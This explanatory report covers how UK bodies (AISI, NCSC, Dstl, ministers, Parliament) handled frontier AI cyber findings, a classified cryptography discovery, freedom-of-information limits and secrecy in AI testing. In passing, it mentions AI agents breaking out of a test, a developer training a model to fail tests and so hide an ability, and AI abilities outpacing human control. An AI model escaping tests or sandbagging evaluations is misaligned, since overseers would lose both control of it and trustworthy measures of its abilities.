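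On 15 April Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote to business leaders. In the letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), they reported AISI's finding and asked companies to discuss cyber security at board level, get a Cyber Essentials certificate and sign up for Early Warning, a free NCSC service that warns organisations of possible attacks on them. The letter came only eight days after Anthropic's announcement, so ministers probably saw the results before the public did.

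The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, published a letter in the Financial Times at about the same time, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. Horne also wrote on the NCSC's website that frontier AI would make software flaws easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit. He thought the long-term effect could still be good if software suppliers used the same tools, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

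Regulators then passed the warning on. The week after the ministers' letter, the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services about AISI's results. The Bank of England planned a meeting on Mythos with the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the NCSC, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. The FCA, the Bank and the Treasury later issued joint advice that referred financial firms to the NCSC's publications. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of software updates as suppliers use AI to find flaws in their own products (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*).

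AISI's finding changed slightly as others passed it on. Kendall and Jarvis described Mythos as "substantially more capable" at cyber attack than any model AISI had tested before, but Ofcom described it as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws. AISI's post partly supports both descriptions, because it reported "continued improvement" on short tasks and "significant improvement" on long attacks. Ofcom also warned of a clear escalation, so its milder wording would not have reassured readers.

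A more serious discrepancy concerns the speed of progress. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that, in AISI's assessment, frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. AISI's post on Mythos contains no doubling time. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that AISI's estimate in February was 4.7 months. Over a year, doubling every four months multiplies a quantity by eight, compared with about 5.9 for doubling every 4.7 months.

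Ministers may have rounded the figure down, or they may have had a newer estimate that included Mythos. In that case, they announced a result that nobody outside government could check. They also wrote of "frontier model capabilities" in general at this point, although AISI's estimate was for cyber tasks. techUK, a trade association, repeated the four-month figure and attributed it to AISI's "latest report".

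Kendall and Jarvis did not pass on AISI's warning that it could not be sure Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. This made little difference to most readers, because the ministers' advice was mainly for companies with weak defences, which AISI's results suggested were at risk.

The ministers, Kendall and Jarvis, mention GCHQ once in their letter, to explain that the NCSC is part of it. They credited AISI with the finding and the NCSC with advice. The agencies may have done more in private, for instance by telling ministers whether hostile groups could get hold of such a model, but none of the published documents shows this.

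### The letters of November 2026

Seven months later AISI wrote directly to the prime minister. In a four-page letter dated 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham received the letter the day before he appeared at the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other House of Commons committees. He asked AISI to publish it.

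He read two passages aloud. In the first, the AISI directors wrote that it was highly uncertain how far the trend would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. In the second, they wrote that they believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control it. News agencies quoted another passage, in which the directors wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

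None of these passages cites an assessment by Dstl, GCHQ or the NCSC. This is unsurprising, because the passages are about whether AI can speed up AI research. That question concerns what happens inside the companies, and AISI is better placed to answer it than a signals intelligence agency or a defence laboratory.

Burnham himself brought up the NCSC, telling the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to it in November than in the previous six months combined. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and science and was one of the questioners, published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham gave no numbers, so the rise could be from five reports to 50 or from 500 to 5,000. It may also partly reflect victims looking harder for signs of AI. The Straits Times described the increase as one in attacks rather than reports.

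The newspaper also attributed to AISI the remark that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, Burnham says this in his own words after reading the passage. As with the doubling time in April, a politician's interpretation reached the public as AISI's finding. This time, readers could at least compare it with the published letter.

After the session the prime minister sent the committee a two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026), which his office published that evening. At the hearing he said that his position came from conversations with AISI, the companies and other leaders, and that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. He did not say whether any of the advice came from the intelligence agencies. He also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Ministers could use it to consider AISI's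 results and the agencies' assessments together.

### The cryptography discovery

In December 2026 the NCSC commented on an AI finding that had reached it by a different route. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries that affected the security of some encryption in current use but posed no immediate and widespread threat to it (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). The companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, later confirmed that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses and that they would not publish their methods (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

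Whitehouse told journalists the next day that the discovery was new and valid, and that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the affected algorithms. When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he referred journalists to the National Security Agency, GCHQ's American counterpart.

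He said more about what people should do. He saw no immediate threat, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weaknesses, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. He said organisations should keep to the NCSC's existing timetable for adopting post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Under that timetable, the most important systems should change over by the end of 2030. The NCSC gave the same advice in a statement on its website.

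The NCSC had already advised organisations not to change their plans in response to separate research, in which Anthropic described a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption itself (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Anthropic had published that work, so outside cryptographers could check whether the NCSC was right, but they cannot check the secret discovery and have to rely on Whitehouse's account of it.

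Whitehouse's briefing is the clearest public evidence that part of GCHQ has learned through a classified channel what frontier models can do. It does not show that British agencies test models in secret. The companies made the discovery, and the US government received it and told the NCSC. Martin's account does not mention AISI. If AISI was not involved, a developer's most serious finding reached the NCSC without going through the institute that Britain set up to learn of such things early.

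### What the law lets people ask for

Anyone can ask a British public body for information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but the Act does not apply to GCHQ or to the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. The NCSC publishes some information by choice, but it has no duty under the Act to answer requests.

Asking AISI for the same material seldom works, because section 23 of the Act exempts information that GCHQ or another listed security body supplied, directly or indirectly, no matter who now holds it. It also exempts information that relates to one of those bodies, so an AISI email about a meeting with the NCSC may be exempt even if AISI's staff wrote all of it. The exemption is absolute, so officials do not have to show that disclosure would cause harm or weigh the public interest in it. They can also refuse to say whether they hold anything if answering would reveal exempt information.

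The Act covers AISI through the Cabinet Office and Dstl through the Ministry of Defence. They can withhold information to safeguard national security, or if disclosure would be likely to harm defence, international relations or someone's commercial interests. Even then, they must normally release the information unless the public interest in withholding it is greater than the public interest in releasing it. A separate exemption protects information a company has given them in confidence, which could include most details of an unreleased model.

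A journalist might ask AISI how many Dstl scientists and how many NCSC staff worked with it on loan in 2026. To withhold the Dstl number, AISI would need to give a reason why releasing that number alone would harm security or defence, and the journalist could challenge the refusal before the Information Commissioner. AISI could withhold the NCSC number under section 23 without giving any such reason. The law would still protect some of Dstl's work absolutely, because a Dstl assessment based on an intelligence report contains information that an intelligence agency supplied indirectly.

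The law thus makes Dstl easier to question than the NCSC, yet far more is public about the NCSC's work with AISI, because the NCSC has to talk to the public to do its job and Dstl does not. Researchers could use the Act to ask about narrow, harmless details of Dstl's part, such as staff on loan, the dates of agreements and the money AISI has paid. Even a refusal could be informative, since officials normally have to name the exemption they rely on.

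### Which committee oversees whom

Parliament divides the oversight of AISI and the agencies in a similar way.

| Body | Freedom of Information Act | Parliamentary committee |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Covered | Unclear since its move to the Cabinet Office |
| Dstl | Covered | Defence Committee |
| GCHQ, including the NCSC | Not covered | Intelligence and Security Committee |

The Intelligence and Security Committee can examine classified work. Parliament appoints its members from MPs and peers nominated by the prime minister. It takes most of its evidence in private, and the prime minister can keep material out of its reports if publication would harm the agencies' work. The committee could ask GCHQ what the agency tells AISI about attackers and whether it tests frontier models itself. There is no public sign that the committee has done so, though it might have asked in private.

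It is less clear which committee is responsible for AISI. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee normally examines the Cabinet Office, where AISI now sits. But Narayan is also a minister in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the committee that covers that department has questioned AISI most closely. The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Chi Onwurah, also wrote to Narayan in September to ask what reporting requirements apply when AI agents break out of a test, and whether voluntary commitments from the companies were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

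Parliament has not always found it easy to question AISI. In July 2026 the business committee asked to meet AISI and received no confirmation for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date during a parliamentary recess, when members would be unavailable. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's new director, Byrne (2026) wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The delay coincided with the July incident and a change of director, which may explain it. AISI gave evidence on 13 October, on a panel with senior officials, after the committee had heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and from four AI companies (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

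In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI but found ten gaps in the UK's AI safety arrangements. These include the lack of independent checks on safety claims, of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to stop a release. The committee also pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when a company and a public body disagree about whether a model is safe. It cited a publicly available speech by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, for the intelligence agencies' view of how dangerous people might use AI.

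The intelligence committee oversees the NCSC as part of GCHQ, but the NCSC sometimes answers ordinary parliamentary committees too. On 25 June the Treasury Committee wrote to it about frontier AI models, and the NCSC replied on 16 July. The committee published both letters in September, the reply under the title *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026). The committee also wrote to the Bank of England on 25 June about frontier AI and cyber security.

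If Dstl gave AISI a wrong classified assumption for a biological test and AISI built the test around it, the Defence Committee could question Dstl and another committee could question AISI, but neither would normally see the assumption. The Intelligence and Security Committee could see secret material, but its job is to examine the intelligence agencies, and it is unclear whether its remit covers AISI's tests. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, could examine every organisation's part in the joint work, but there is no public sign that it has.

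### The case for secrecy

Secrecy has three main justifications. The most obvious is that published details could help an attacker, which is probably why AISI has said nothing about its plans for dual-use science.

Leaking questions can also spoil a test that contains nothing dangerous. If the questions appear online, a developer may train a model on them by accident, and the model will score well without being more capable. A developer who wanted to hide an ability could train a model to fail them. AISI would have to write new questions, and could no longer compare new models with old ones on the same test.

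The last justification is that companies need to trust AISI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. One could argue the same about publishing results, since a company that expects embarrassment may send fewer models. But OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves described serious weaknesses that AISI found, after dealing with them. This suggests that companies can accept disclosure if they have time to make repairs first.

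### What secrecy costs

Ministers told business leaders in April that AISI gave the government an "independently verified" assessment of AI's capabilities. AISI checks developers' models independently, but hardly anyone checks AISI's own tests. Firms such as Irregular and non-profits such as SecureBio run their own tests on some of the same models, so someone would probably notice a large mistake about a model's general ability. A mistake in a test that only AISI can run, or in a judgement based on secret information, could go unnoticed for years.

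AISI depends on the companies for access to their models and on ministers for money. Both would sometimes prefer a softer or more alarming conclusion. Nothing in the public record shows that either has influenced a result, but outsiders cannot rule it out because AISI chooses what to publish.

Developers may also control what others publish. Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The company may have had good reasons, such as protecting its security measures, but readers of an evaluator's report need to know who removed material from it and why.

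### Ways to disclose more

AISI could publish a register of its tests a few months after each one. For every model, it would list the dates, the subjects tested, whether the test came before release, and whether AISI had published the result or withheld it as proprietary, sensitive or a matter of national security. This would remove most of the uncertainty about how selective the published results are, without revealing any test questions. AISI would need to use the same list of subjects for every model, because if it listed a subject only when testers were worried, the listing would reveal the finding. Companies might object to a record of unreleased models, but AISI could leave those out until launch.

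Readers would learn more from redacted summaries. The NCSC already publishes assessments of how AI will affect cyber attacks, the latest covering the period to 2027. In it, the NCSC says how likely it thinks each development is, for example that AI will "almost certainly" continue to help with parts of an intrusion, and warns that technical surprises are likely. It can do this without revealing its sources, and readers can later compare its judgements with events. AISI and Dstl could publish something similar for biology, saying how confident they are that current models would help a trained person and whether their view has changed since the last report.

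A summary still depends on the judgement of the people who write it. To check that judgement, the government could let a few outside experts with security clearance see the complete tests, the risk models and the withheld results. The experts could then say publicly whether the evidence supports AISI's conclusions. AISI has already let an outside group, METR, see the transcripts from the July incident, although those were confidential rather than classified.

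Cleared reviewers would also have weaknesses. Most experts on nerve agents or state hacking have worked for the government, and a reviewer who hopes for more access may be reluctant to criticise. The government could appoint reviewers for a fixed term and have someone other than AISI decide which parts of their report to withhold. Reviewers would be most useful for the biological tests, where the public sees least and AISI most needs someone to tell it when a harmless substitute is a poor guide to the real agent.
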